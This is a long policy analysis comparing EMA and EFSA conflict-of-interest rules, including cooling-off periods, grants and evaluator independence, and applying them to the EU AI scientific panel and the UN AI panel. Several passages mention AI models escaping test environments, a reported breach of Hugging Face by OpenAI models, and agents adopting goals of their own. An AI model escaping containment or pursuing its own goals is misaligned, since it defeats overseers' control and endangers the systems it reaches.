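The committee gave a negative opinion on 26 July, four months after the cancelled hearing. It found that the benefits were too small to outweigh the risks, according to Alzheimer Europe's *Eisai and Biogen to seek re-examination of the negative EMA opinion* (2024). The companies asked for a re-examination, and in November the committee recommended approval. In 2025 the Commission referred the case to an appeal committee of national representatives, which gave no opinion. The Commission authorised the drug that April. The repeated meeting explains only part of this delay, and nobody can say whether the first group's advice would have led to a different result.

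### EMA's new policy and its critics

EMA published a draft of its new policy in October 2024, received 35 comments in a month, adopted the policy in December and applied it from 1 May 2025. The table compares the policy that the Court examined with the one now in force, for an expert with a current interest in one drug.

| | 2016 policy | Policy since May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs affected | That drug; rival drugs only if there were one or two of them, and then only for chairs, rapporteurs and others in leading roles | That drug and any other for the same condition |
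| What a trial investigator in an advisory group must miss | Final deliberations and vote | The discussion as well |
| Advisory groups compared with committees | Looser rules | Mostly the same rules |

The drug industry's European federation, EFPIA (2024), warned that strict rules could worsen a shortage of experts. Regulators often look for experts among the doctors who run clinical trials, and non-commercial trials in the EU had fallen from 1,250 in 2018 to 966 in 2023. EFPIA also feared that the phrase "the same condition" would cover more drugs than "rival products" had, and would shut out experts in fields such as gene therapy, which already have few.

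EFPIA's members have an interest in looser rules, because they would like EMA to consult doctors who know their products. But the European Society of Endocrinology, a medical association, also told EMA that the policy might exclude a large number of top experts. EMA replied in its *Outcome of Public consultation on Policy 0044* (2025) that its committees would hardly change, because most of their members are long-serving staff of national authorities. It conceded that advisory groups might become harder to fill, so it might have to look beyond doctors who had run trials to those who treat patients with the disease. It could still hear a few specialists with conflicts of interest as expert witnesses.

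Patient groups feared exclusion for a different reason. Companies often ask the few experienced patient representatives what patients need. EFA (2025), a federation of allergy and airways patients' associations, warned that EMA might shut these representatives out of key discussions simply because they had given that advice. Two patient organisations asked EMA to exempt community advisory boards, on which patients advise companies on research into their disease. EMA refused because the boards help guide the development of medicines. It counts a seat on one as consultancy, so a patient who currently advises a company on its general strategy cannot take part in EMA's work at all. Cancer Patients Europe was more positive, because representatives of organisations that receive company grants could still take part.

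Others wanted stricter rules. In the individual comments that EMA (2025) published, eight academics asked it to extend the restrictions to comparable or indirectly related products. Pharma Mar asked it to bar hospital and university staff from work on their institution's products and on rival products. EMA rejected both ideas, saying that a broader exclusion would deprive it of essential expertise, and kept the main principles of its draft. It did grant one EFPIA request, a commitment to review the policy, and must now do so by 30 April 2028.

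The companies behind lecanemab raised an objection that matters for AI. BioArctic complained that excluding experts with industry ties had left the neurology group with people who had publicly backed competing theories of Alzheimer's disease. Eisai wanted EMA to treat such statements as a conflict of interest. EMA answered that its groups include people with different views, and that excluding experts for their opinions would violate freedom of speech and go beyond what impartiality requires.

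The two rulings do not settle this dispute, because both concerned commercial ties. Many AI experts have said publicly how dangerous they think advanced models are, and a developer that received an unwelcome decision could easily repeat Eisai's argument. EMA's answer would also suit the AI panel, because excluding everyone who had taken a position on AI risk would leave few experienced members. The answer is less convincing for a small working group, where a rapporteur and two contributors may all hold the same view.

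### How a developer might challenge an alert

No court has yet applied these principles to the AI panel, and an alert differs legally from an opinion on a medicine. EMA's committee must give an opinion on every application, and the Commission must then grant or refuse it. The AI panel acts on its own initiative, and its alert imposes no duty on the developer.

EU courts review acts that have binding legal effects, so a developer probably could not challenge the panel's alert. It would have to wait for a binding decision, such as a fine or the designation of its model as having systemic risk, and then argue that an expert's conflict of interest had tainted the procedure. D & A Pharma took this route. The courts dismissed its claim against EMA because the Commission had made the decision, but they examined EMA's procedure because the Commission had relied on it.

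The outcome would depend on how heavily the Commission had relied on the alert. The Court stressed that the expert group's opinion could have a decisive influence on EMA and, through EMA, on the Commission. If the AI Office designated a model soon after an alert and added little analysis of its own, the developer would have a strong case. If the AI Office first tested the model, obtained documents and heard the developer, it could argue that the alert had only prompted the investigation. That argument would be weaker if the same member with a conflict of interest had also advised on the measures as rapporteur.

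The Commission could also argue that one member among 60 has less influence than one among a dozen. The Court was thinking of a small group. But it did not say how large a group must be before a single conflict stops mattering, so relying on this argument would be risky.

The Hopveus ruling makes ties to rival developers hard to ignore, since a court would probably regard the leading general-purpose models as rivals. The researcher with OpenAI shares should therefore step aside from an alert about Anthropic as well as one about OpenAI. She should miss both the discussion and the vote, because she could influence her colleagues during the discussion. But if absent members still count when the majority is calculated, each exclusion makes a majority harder to reach. The Commission would then have a practical reason to keep experts whom the law gives it reason to exclude.

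Much of the panel's other work carries less legal risk because it doesn't involve handling any one company's affairs. A developer would find it difficult to invoke Article 41 when members design a general benchmark or discuss research on loss of control. A member with modest ties could take part in that work more safely than in a case against a named company.

The rulings also strengthen the case for writing down which university jobs and minor contracts are acceptable. The Court of Justice could protect university hospital staff partly because EMA's policy exempted research organisations. The regulation on the AI panel has no such exemption. EU institutions must also follow the rules they publish, so a developer that found a panel member with a minor testing contract could accuse the Commission of ignoring its own call for candidates. Judges might reply that the call was only a recruitment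 notice and gave developers no rights.

An annulment would come late. The Court annulled the Commission's refusal to authorise Hopveus three years and eight months after the decision, and few AI models stay in use that long. A developer might still sue to recover a large fine or to weaken the Commission's position in the next case.

Lawsuits are much less likely to expose a panel member who is too friendly to a developer than one who is biased against it. If a member who owned shares in a developer talked her colleagues out of issuing an alert about it, the developer would have no reason to complain. Anyone else would struggle to find a decision to challenge or to learn what she had said in a confidential meeting. The threat of litigation therefore pushes the Commission to remove experts who might gain from a finding against a company, but gives it little reason to remove those who might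 gain if the panel stays silent.

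## Cooling-off periods before and after panel service

An expert who resigned from a company last month may know its products better than anyone outside it, and may still feel loyal to former colleagues. EFSA and EMA therefore continue to treat some interests as conflicts for a fixed time after they end, usually two years at EFSA and three at EMA. EU bodies also use cooling-off periods to limit the jobs that people take after they leave. The Commission's regulation on the AI panel contains neither kind of cooling-off period.

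### Two years at EFSA, three at EMA

EFSA explains in its 2024 policy that past work for the food industry can make people think the industry has captured its regulator. The agency keeps a company's former employees, managers, consultants and scientific advisers off a panel for two years if their work overlapped with the panel's subject. Former staff of activist associations also wait two years. Close relatives' past jobs count too, so a toxicologist whose husband left a packaging company a year ago could not join the panel that assesses packaging. Chairs and vice-chairs currently must wait five years after a job in the panel's field, but two after consultancy or a seat on a company's board (EFSA's table of interests and roles).

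EMA rarely bars former industry staff from its committees. Someone who left a drug company last month can join at once, but she cannot take part in work on that company's drugs for three years. If she was an adviser on one drug rather than an employee, the restriction covers only that drug. The rule is stricter for chairs of the scientific committees, who must not have worked for a drug company, advised one or run a company's trial in the past three years.

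| Interest that has ended | EFSA panel member | EMA committee member |
|---|---|---|
| Job at a company | Two years off panels on the same subject | Three years off that company's drugs |
| Advice on one product | Two years off panels on the same subject | Three years off that drug |
| Shares | No restriction after the sale | No restriction after the sale |
| Spouse's job at a company | Two years off panels on the same subject | No restriction |

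EMA's longer period restricts most experts less, because they can start work immediately and miss only a few agenda items. The period also applies only to experts who worked for companies that make the kind of product they will judge. Former employees of medical device makers face no restriction on a medicines committee, and former drug company staff face none when they help EMA manage device shortages.

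Experts could abuse any rule that depends on when an interest ended. A consultant who advises the same company every spring might claim each summer that her interest was over. EMA prevents this by treating a recurring contract as a current interest.

EFSA uses a method close to EMA's for meetings where experts from national authorities and elsewhere review draft pesticide assessments. It waives the general two-year wait for experts who now work for a public institution, but they still may not deal with an application from a company they worked for or advised in the previous two years.

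### Which former employers should count

EFSA's critics have mainly disputed the scope of its cooling-off period. An expert who stopped advising a dairy company last month can join the plant health panel at once, because the two subjects do not overlap. In 2014 the European Parliament asked EFSA to apply a two-year period to interests across the commercial agrifood sector, and in 2016 it rejected the agency's reasons for refusing. The next year Parliament asked EFSA to cover every company whose products the agency assesses, and any organisation those companies fund.

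The main question is whether a former adviser is likely to favour only her old client or the industry as a whole. EFSA's narrow rule is enough if she favours only the client. But if years of working with companies have made her sympathetic to all of them, the subject of her old contract is a poor guide to her bias. Votes on American drug committees give Parliament's position some support, because members with ties only to a sponsor's competitors also leaned slightly towards approval.

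Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, wanted EFSA's cooling-off period to last five years and cover all regulated companies. It supported this with its own report, *Recruitment Errors* (2017), which found that 46% of the 211 experts on EFSA's ten panels had a financial conflict of interest, down from 59% in a similar count in 2013.

The group used only the experts' own declarations and CVs, and looked back five years. It counted a direct conflict if a regulated company had paid the expert or her research team, or if she had owned shares in one. It counted an indirect conflict if she held a position in an organisation that got more than 20% of its funding from such companies. By its corrected figures, 26.5% of the experts had direct conflicts, 30.3% had indirect ones and 10.9% had both. About 19% of the experts therefore had only indirect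 conflicts.

Corporate Europe Observatory used a longer period than EFSA and a lower threshold for organisations' industry funding, so its figures do not show that EFSA broke its own rules in half of its appointments. For example, a research institute with a public mission that gets 35% of its money from companies and the rest from governments counts as a public institution under EFSA's present rules, and work there in the public interest creates no conflict. Corporate Europe Observatory would count everyone who worked there as conflicted. The group also stressed that a conflict was no judgement on an expert's integrity, and blamed EFSA for a recruitment error.

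Its finding about reappointments is harder to dismiss. Just over half of the members had served on the previous panels, and in 2013 the group had found conflicts among about 59% of those returning members, the same rate as among all members. If EFSA had favored experts with fewer ties when reappointing members, the rate among returning members should have been lower. The fall to 46% may mean that EFSA recruited newcomers who were more independent, but the group conceded that experts might have left more out of their declarations.

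Before EFSA's Management Board voted on a new policy in June 2017, the agency's executives advised against comprehensive rules, which they considered "too impactful", according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2017). EFSA said that a five-year cooling-off period would lose it roughly twice as much expertise as the two-year rule, in a response quoted in Greens/EFA's *We want to get rid of conflict of interests* (2017). The Greens, who also wanted five years, asked why so few scientists could say they had taken no industry money in the past two, and called for more public research funding. More funding might help in the long run, but EFSA had to fill panels the following year.

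The board kept both the two-year period and the narrow scope. EFSA announced in its press release that it would bar people who had recently worked for "organisations that work in areas covered by EFSA's remit", which is what Parliament had asked for. But as Corporate Europe Observatory (2017) pointed out, the policy itself referred only to matters within the mandate of the particular expert group. Board members admitted in their public discussion that there was a "grey zone".

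Some of that uncertainty remains. Under the main text of EFSA's 2025 rules, past work counts only if it concerns the group's mandate. The table that officers use to screen declarations has no such limit for past jobs in the food industry. A chemist who left a sweetener company a year ago could join the animal health panel under the text, but would have to wait another year under the table. If officers follow the table, EFSA has given Parliament much of what it wanted for former employees, though not for former consultants.

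Economisti Associati, the consultancy that evaluated the policy for EFSA, advised the agency not to assess every interest against its whole remit, because this would severely limit its ability to find experts. Much of the evidence came from interviews and a survey, and respondents' opinions partly reflected their own interests. EFSA's staff and experts often worried about longer cooling-off periods, while organisations representing outside stakeholders were more open to them.

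None of these arguments establishes how long a cooling-off period should be, so the length is largely a convention. EFSA chose two years, EMA three and the Greens five, for much the same reasons, and nobody in the dispute offered a measurement of how quickly an expert's loyalty to a former employer fades.

### From EFSA to Syngenta

The best-known case of someone moving from an agency to industry is that of Suzy Renckens. For five years, until 31 March 2008, she headed the unit that supported EFSA's panel on genetically modified organisms. On 15 May she joined Syngenta, a company that makes genetically engineered plants, as head of biotech regulatory affairs, a job that included dealing with bodies such as EFSA.

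The rules for EU staff required her to inform EFSA before taking any job within two years of leaving. EFSA could then forbid the job, or attach conditions, if it related to her work in her last three years there and could conflict with the agency's legitimate interests. She emailed her former colleagues about her new job on 19 May, four days after starting it, and said that she would be among those asking about progress on specific files. EFSA did not contact her about her obligations until December 2009, after the campaign group Testbiotech asked how the agency had handled the move. By then she had attended meetings with EFSA as part of an industry delegation.

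Testbiotech complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. EFSA replied that she had run a secretariat and taken no decisions, since only the panel's members could adopt scientific opinions. The Ombudsman accepted that there might have been no conflict, but considered EFSA's reasoning too narrow. The Ombudsman said EFSA should have compared her old tasks with her new ones and considered what she had learned in five years about how the panels worked. EFSA said it had made an assessment at the time, but could not produce a record of one.

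The Ombudsman found maladministration and in December 2011 recommended that EFSA acknowledge its failure, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *European Ombudsman demands EFSA admits failure over revolving door* (2011) reported. EFSA never did so. In the final decision of May 2013, the Ombudsman criticised EFSA for this but did not refer the matter to Parliament, because the agency had improved its procedures. When another employee left for industry in 2011, EFSA compared the employee's old and new jobs in writing and imposed conditions.

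The Ombudsman also pointed out that negotiating for a job can create a conflict of interest even before the employee leaves. EFSA then told staff to disclose such negotiations, but it treated them as a possible conflict only once the employee had an offer and her tasks affected the agency's decisions. The Ombudsman rightly thought this too narrow, because someone who hopes for an offer has at least as much reason to please a company as someone who already has one.

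### Thomas Lönngren's consultancy

Thomas Lönngren's case was more sensitive because he had run the agency, serving as EMA's executive director until 31 December 2010. Three days before he left, he told the chair of EMA's Management Board that he would become a consultant to the drug industry, among others, and take up non-executive board positions (Lönngren (2010)). The chair, Pat O'Mahony, replied within two weeks that EMA had no objections, relying on Lönngren's assurances that there would be no conflict of interest (O'Mahony (2011)).

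The BMJ's *Lobby groups call for closure of “revolving door” between drug regulators and industry* reported that Lönngren had become a director of a new company, Pharma Executive Consulting, on 10 November, while he still worked for EMA. In February 2011 he sent the agency a list of his activities, which included strategic advice to the drug regulation consultancy NDA, a board seat at an Australian biotechnology company, and work for a venture capital firm that invested in health care.

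The board then looked more closely. EMA's *Decision of the Management Board under Article 16 of the Staff Regulations* (2011) allowed these activities but set limits for two years from his departure:

- no managerial, executive or consultative role in drug companies or industry associations
- no advice on products in EMA's field
- no contact with EMA's staff or committee members in the course of his business
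- no representing anyone at meetings with the agency

The first two limits mainly stop a former director from selling what he knows, and the other two stop him from using his contacts. EMA said in a press release that the board had identified these two risks and that its members regretted how late he had told them the details. Still, the line between general strategy and product advice is hard for outsiders to enforce, especially at a consultancy whose clients need help with particular products.

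Parliament postponed its approval of EMA's accounts for 2010 mainly because of conflicts of interest among some of the agency's staff (European Parliament). Monica Macovei, the MEP who led that work, later proposed financial sanctions for EFSA employees who ignored a cooling-off period, according to Just Food. Neither agency's procedures had provided that remedy in these cases.

### What the agencies ask of people who leave now

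Under EFSA's policy, former employees, including the executive director, must obtain clearance for any gainful activity they plan in the two years after they leave. For two years, former members of its Management Board need only tell EFSA about any professional work that overlaps with its mission, and the agency publishes a register of these activities.

The scientists who write EFSA's opinions don't have to tell the agency about jobs they take after their terms end, even if they go straight to a company whose product they assessed. Economisti Associati suggested that EFSA ask panel members to report later jobs, as board members do, but EFSA did not add this duty when it revised its rules in 2025. This may be partly because panel members serve part-time and have careers elsewhere, which gives the agency a weaker claim to control what they do next.

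EMA instead focuses on the last weeks of service and stops a committee member's work as soon as she reports a planned industry job. This deals with the temptation to please a future employer, provided the member reports the plan honestly. But EMA's policy on experts does not restrict the new job itself.

### After service on the AI panel

The AI panel's members have about as much freedom after they leave as EFSA's. Under the EU treaty, they must keep confidential information secret even after their service ends. The European Commission's regulation does not require them to report a later job or restrict them from taking one. An AI Office official who left for OpenAI would have to notify the Commission under the rules for EU staff, but a panel member who made the same move would not, even after advising that official on OpenAI's case.

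Confidentiality rules are a weak safeguard by themselves. Suppose a rapporteur reads Anthropic's confidential account of how Claude escaped a test environment, then joins Google six months later. Even without handing over a document, she could help Google because she would remember which safeguards failed. The only penalty specified in the Commission's regulation is dismissal from the panel, which has no effect on someone who has already left.

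A general ban on working for developers would go too far. Members serve part-time for two years, and the Commission pays them only when they act as rapporteur or contributor on a task that the AI Office has requested. Companies hire most new doctoral graduates in computing, so a long ban would mainly deter younger researchers and have little effect on professors with permanent posts.

The limits that EMA set for Lönngren suggest a less burdensome approach. For two years, former members could be required to report jobs with providers and barred from representing a provider before the AI Office. Rapporteurs and contributors who had seen a company's confidential material could also be barred from working for its competitors on the same subject. These duties would probably need a clear legal basis, such as an amendment to the regulation or a commitment that members sign on appointment, because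 the panel's rules of procedure may not bind former members.

### Recent leavers and the AI panel

The Commission sets no waiting period before the term of office, so an engineer could resign from a developer one day and apply the next. Officials would see the job on her declaration, which covers five years, and could keep her away from certain tasks. But they would be using their own judgement, with no published rule to cite if the company or a critic objected.

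EFSA's two-year bar would affect AI experts more severely than food experts. A food scientist whose past work overlaps with one panel's subject can often join another. The Commission has only one AI panel, and its subject covers every developer of general-purpose models, so someone who had recently left one of these companies would have no other panel to join. That broad coverage also means the long dispute about which companies the bar applies to would hardly arise.

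The panel's fixed terms would lengthen a two-year wait. Someone who left OpenAI in July 2024 would have missed the June 2026 appointments by a month. Unless a seat became vacant, her next chance would come in June 2028, when her inside knowledge would be almost four years old. At least one current member would also have been ineligible. Miles Brundage announced in October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, so he could not have joined until October 2026.

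AI development changes a lot in two years. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, in September 2024. Former developer employees who met a two-year cooling-off requirement in June 2026 would have left their companies before that release, so they would have little first-hand knowledge of how developers now train and test such models.

Yet if knowledge of AI development ages quickly, that is also a reason not to rely on people who have recently left a developer. If a developer rebuilds its systems every few months, an engineer who joins the panel straight from the company will be out of date well before her two-year term ends. The Commission would have accepted a recent tie to the company in exchange for knowledge that lasts perhaps a year. Whether or not it admits her, it will need other ways to learn how developers currently work,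 such as requests for information.

Some of what former staff know stays useful much longer. They may remember how managers weighed a safety problem against a release date, or which internal documents to ask for. They can often recognise an answer that is accurate but evasive. This knowledge would still be useful after a two-year wait, so a cooling-off period mainly deprives a panel of detailed knowledge of current systems, especially of developers' own security.

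Ties to a company also end at different speeds. A salary stops on the last day, friendships with former colleagues fade gradually, and an expert's connection with her own past work may never end. EFSA sets no time limit on that last tie. An expert may not take part when the panel reviews a study of hers, however old, and she cannot join the group at all if that study is its main subject. On the AI panel, someone who designed the environment from which an OpenAI model escaped would be judging her own work, even if she had left long before the incident.

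Unsold equity is the largest tie that a rule based on job dates would miss. Suppose one researcher left a developer three years ago and still holds shares worth €1.5 million, while another left three months ago and holds none. A two-year cooling-off period would admit the first and reject the second, although the first has far more to lose from a decision against the company. EFSA and EMA avoid this problem by barring current shareholders, but a cooling-off period alone would make the AI panel look more independent than it is.

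Neither agency's rule on sold shares fits AI perfectly. A food scientist who has sold a few shares on the stock exchange no longer has a reason to care about their price, so no restriction seems necessary. But a private AI company may buy back a former employee's shares at a price it sets. The former employee could then receive €1.5 million from the developer in May and advise on its case in June. A sensible rule would start the cooling-off period on the date of the last payment or the last day she held shares, whichever came later, and would treat a large buy-back like a salary.

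EMA's method, which lets experts serve but restricts their work on their former company, would suit people who hold no equity. If the imagined researcher had sold her shares on the open market, she could join the panel now but would have to stay out of OpenAI's case until three years after she left. In the meantime, she could help with Anthropic's case and with general work on tests and benchmarks. For the same three years, EMA would not let a former employee who had worked on a particular drug lead the assessment of any drug for the same condition. By analogy, she could not lead the assessment of any rival's general-purpose model.

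This would preserve most of her expertise, but the panel would lose it in the OpenAI case, where she knows the most. The Commission would first have to decide whether absent members count as votes against an alert.

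## Research grants, employers' contracts and donors

Much of the money that companies spend on experts goes to the institutions where they work. A food company may pay for a doctoral student in a professor's laboratory, a drug company may give a grant to a hospital, and an AI developer may hire the institute where a researcher works. The researcher's salary stays the same, but she could lose colleagues, equipment or her job if the company stopped paying. EFSA limits how much company money an expert's team can take. EMA allows most grants to institutions but treats some employers like drug companies. Experts on the AI panel must declare research support, and officials decide whether it matters.

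### EFSA's 25% ceiling

EFSA allows private money to make up at most 25% of the research budget of an expert and her team in the relevant sector. If a team of toxicologists has €500,000 for research on food packaging, for example, its leader can join the packaging panel only if companies provide no more than €125,000 of it.

EFSA counts money from companies and industry associations, but not companies' contributions to publicly funded projects, such as those in the EU's research programmes. If €50,000 of the €150,000 came through such a project, only €100,000 would count and the team's leader could join after all. EFSA justifies this on the grounds that EU policy encourages companies and public bodies to do research together. A public funder also usually has a say in what the project studies, which gives the company less control. But the team would depend on the €50,000 just as much as if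 the company had paid it directly.

A percentage measures a team's dependence better than a fixed sum would, because a €100,000 grant could sustain a small group but make little difference to a large institute. However, a percentage limit favours wealthy teams, since one with a budget of €10 million could accept €2.5 million from companies. A team over the limit can also get back within it without giving up any company money. If the toxicologists with €150,000 from companies won another public grant of €100,000, their budget would rise to €600,000 and the companies' share would fall to exactly 25%.

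The ceiling applies to total private funding, so a team that gets 20% of its budget from one packaging company passes, while a team that gets 6% from each of five companies fails. But the first team depends more on a single company, and the votes on American drug committees suggest that such ties are more worrying. EFSA also applies its two-year cooling-off period to research funding, so a professor may still have to wait after a large company-funded project ends.

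The Commission would have to define the relevant sector before it could apply the same ceiling to the AI panel. Suppose a professor's group has €2 million for AI research and spends €400,000 of it on testing the safety of language models, including €300,000 from Google. Google provides 15% of the group's AI budget but 75% of its safety-testing budget. Using the second figure, which is closer to the panel's work, would exclude her.

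Free computing credits would cause a bigger problem, because EFSA's definition covers only financial support. A team might have €400,000 of public money, €100,000 in cash from a developer and €300,000 of the developer's computing credits. The developer's share of its budget is 20% if the Commission ignores the credits and 50% if it counts them. The credits may cost the developer much less than their list price, but the fairest value is probably what the team would otherwise have paid for the same computing.

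Charitable foundations are also hard to classify. EFSA counts funding from private bodies that represent industry interests, but a foundation with a large shareholding in a developer might not meet that description. If the Commission counted such foundations as industry, the ceiling could exclude many AI safety researchers, because their field depends on a few large funders. If it did not, a team funded entirely by an investor in Anthropic could be treated as having no private funding.

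### Grants to institutions at EMA

EMA's restrictions depend mainly on who receives the money. If a drug company pays a fee or grant to a cancer specialist personally, she can't take any role at the agency while the payments continue. If it gives the same sum to her hospital to support her research, she can join the committee and vote on that company's drugs. While the grant lasts, it only prevents her from leading the assessment of those drugs and, if she chairs the committee, from chairing the discussion of them.

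EU law partly explains the difference. It bars EMA's experts from having interests in the drug industry that could affect their impartiality, but only requires them to register indirect interests. EMA classes grants to institutions as indirect. It therefore treats a €2,000 lecture fee as a more serious interest than a €500,000 grant that pays for a specialist's research nurses, even though the specialist may care more about the grant.

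EMA counts a grant as an interest only if it specifically supports the expert's own work, so a company's gift to a hospital's heart unit is not an interest for a cancer specialist there. But the AI panel's form covers support to the whole research entity. EMA is stricter when a researcher develops a drug under an agreement between her institution and a company, and classes this work as a direct interest. By the same logic, a professor who helped Google train a model under a joint agreement would have a more serious tie than a colleague who studied existing models with a Google grant.

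The table shows how the three systems treat a team leader whose €500,000 research budget includes €150,000 from one company.

| | While the grant lasts | After it ends |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA | Cannot join a panel on that subject | Two-year cooling-off period |
| EMA | Can join the committee and vote, but cannot lead the assessment of the company's drugs | No restriction |
| AI panel | Must declare it; officials decide | Must declare it for five years; officials decide |

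### Are AI evaluators contractors or investigators?

Some experts work for organisations that sell services to the industry. EMA counts such an organisation as a drug company if it does outsourced research, development or marketing for one. This includes contract research organisations, which run trials and other studies, and consultancies that help with applications for approval. Their employees can't take any role at EMA, even if they have never worked on the drug in question. These firms need drug companies' business, so their staff have a reason to avoid seeming difficult.

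Some AI evaluators sell their services to developers in much the same way. If the Commission adopted EMA's definition, an evaluation company that tested models for a fee would count as a developer on two grounds. Testing a model before release is part of developing it, and the results help the model's developer show that it has met its duties under the AI Act. All of the company's staff would be ineligible for the panel.

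Evaluators could reply that they are more like the doctors who run clinical trials. These investigators test drugs that someone else made, and a bad result is as legitimate as a good one. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) treats this work as an indirect interest, and does the same for membership of a data monitoring committee. Committee members are outside experts who work independently of the company and review a trial's results while it is running, knowing which patients received the drug.

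The two comparisons differ mainly in what happens to the expert's employer if the company takes its business elsewhere. A hospital would go on treating patients, but an evaluation company whose only clients are three developers might have to close. It is therefore reasonable to classify evaluators by the share of their income that comes from developers. A university team that gets a tenth of its budget from developers resembles an investigator, while a company that gets most of its income from them resembles a contract research organisation.

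EMA does not count it as a direct interest when a company only supplies the drug for a trial that researchers designed themselves. A developer that gives a team free access to an unreleased model and lets the team design its own tests is doing much the same. The comparison fails if the developer can choose the tests or stop the team from publishing, because the team would then be working on the developer's terms. Computing credits are more like a grant, since the team can use them for many purposes.

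| Arrangement with a developer | Closest equivalent at EMA | Result if the Commission copied EMA |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's employer lives mainly on testing contracts | Contract research organisation | Cannot serve |
| The expert runs one paid test at a university | Investigator in a company's trial | Can serve, but not on that model or its rivals |
| The expert's team gets computing credits | Grant to an institution | Can serve, but cannot lead work on that developer |
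| The expert's team gets free access for its own study | Drug supplied for a researcher's own trial | Access alone is not a direct interest |

Counting evaluators as investigators would help them less than it seems, because an evaluator who had been paid to test one leading model would also have to avoid cases about rival models. She could still work on benchmarks and testing methods, where the panel probably needs her most.

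Read literally, the Commission's ban on contracts with providers covers only the member's own contracts. A professor who signed a €2,000 testing contract could lose her seat, while a manager at an evaluation company that depended on OpenAI's fees could keep hers, because her contract is with the company. At least two panel members co-founded organisations that test advanced models, so officials have probably had to consider this. The declaration form is little help because it covers research support to a candidate's institution, and a fee for testing a model is arguably payment for a service, which a candidate could honestly leave out.

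### How the AI Office plans to score evaluators

The AI Office has begun to define independence for evaluators that developers hire. A code of practice on how providers can show they comply with the AI Act provides for external evaluators. In June 2026 the European Commission invited experts to an online workshop on the qualifications and independence these evaluators should have (*Call for participants*, 2026).

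The AI Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended a meeting on 15 July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office presented a proposal that included a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It wants evaluators to be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. For example, a developer would have managerial influence if one of its executives sat on the evaluator's board, and operational influence if it decided which tests to run. Participants were broadly positive but asked for clarification, including of the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The AI Office published its answers on 21 October and said that its views might change as the field develops.

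A score can record degrees of dependence, whereas EMA's definition only sorts firms into drug companies and others. If the AI Office adds the scores for skill and independence together, an evaluator's high skill could make up for close ties to a developer. Setting a minimum for each score would prevent this.

The workshop also had a conflict of interest. The AI Office chose participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some were probably commenting on criteria that would later decide how much work their own organisations could get. The office had little choice, because few other people understand model evaluation. Evaluators' interests differ from those of developers, since evaluators gain when the law requires more external testing. An evaluator on the AI panel might be tough on every developer and still not be a neutral adviser on whether testing should be compulsory.

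According to its invitation, the workshop did not cover the AI panel or the independent experts whom the Commission can appoint for its own model evaluations. As a result, the AI Office may have more detailed criteria for the evaluators that OpenAI hires than for the employers of its own advisers. It could easily use the same scores for both. A panel member whose employer scored badly on financial independence from a developer could then stay out of that developer's cases.

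The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, followed calls by the heads of several AI companies for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also say developers should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings.

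These conditions would still allow a developer to pay for the evaluation. A fixed fee removes the reward for a favourable report, but the evaluator may still want the next contract. The signatories partly address this by asking developers to use several evaluators and let them report where they disagree, which would make an unusually lenient one easier to spot. The European Commission has since asked experts about embedded evaluations in its *Call for participants* for a workshop on evaluations of models with systemic risk.

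Evaluators may soon depend on developers for even more of their income if AI audits become mandatory and each developer hires its own auditor. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). EMA also gets most of its income from the drug companies it regulates, but EU law sets the fees, and a company cannot withhold them or choose another agency because it dislikes an opinion. AI developers could similarly pay a compulsory fee to a public body, which would choose the evaluators.

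### The UN panel's rules and donors

Ties to donors can be harder to trace than contracts. The best-known dispute about such ties in AI concerns the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations set up in August 2025. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three years. They review research on AI and publish an annual report and shorter briefs. They have no regulatory powers, so a conflict of interest there could distort public debate but not directly lead to a fine.

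The panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest and to keep doing so after appointment. An earlier United Nations draft (2025) only encouraged disclosure, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The final text refers to interests that "may affect impartiality or independence" and does not mention perceived conflicts, which EFSA's definition includes.

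The resolution allows no more than two members with the same employer or nationality and excludes UN employees. It does not exclude industry staff, set a cooling-off period or recusal procedure, or require declarations to be published. According to the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), members promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, but that would not stop a member from worrying about her salary or shares.

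The governments that negotiated the resolution broadly agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. But they could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. For the UN's panels on climate change and biodiversity, plenaries of governments decide such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended much stricter rules, with a main committee that had no direct ties to industry or government and at most three experts with industry ties in each working group.

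Ties to governments also caused concern. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, Ukraine raised a potential conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

The resolution also encourages companies, foundations and governments to support the panel with donations, which must be public. In its July 2026 report, the panel's secretariat thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic work. The secretariat said the panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them.

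Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report gave no amounts or conditions for the donations and no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that this was "not evidence of capture". They called on the UN's member states and Secretariat, rather than the panel, to have this information published and to set up a permanent conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal. They also proposed pooled funding, so that nobody could connect one government's money with a particular report. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, disclosed that it had itself received grants from the Omidyar Network.

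The dispute sharpened in September. On the 21st the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, on the incident in which OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, reported that OpenAI's case showed developers had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own. Four days later Ahmed reported in Byline Times that the panel had "close ties to donors who financed the AI giants" it had assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

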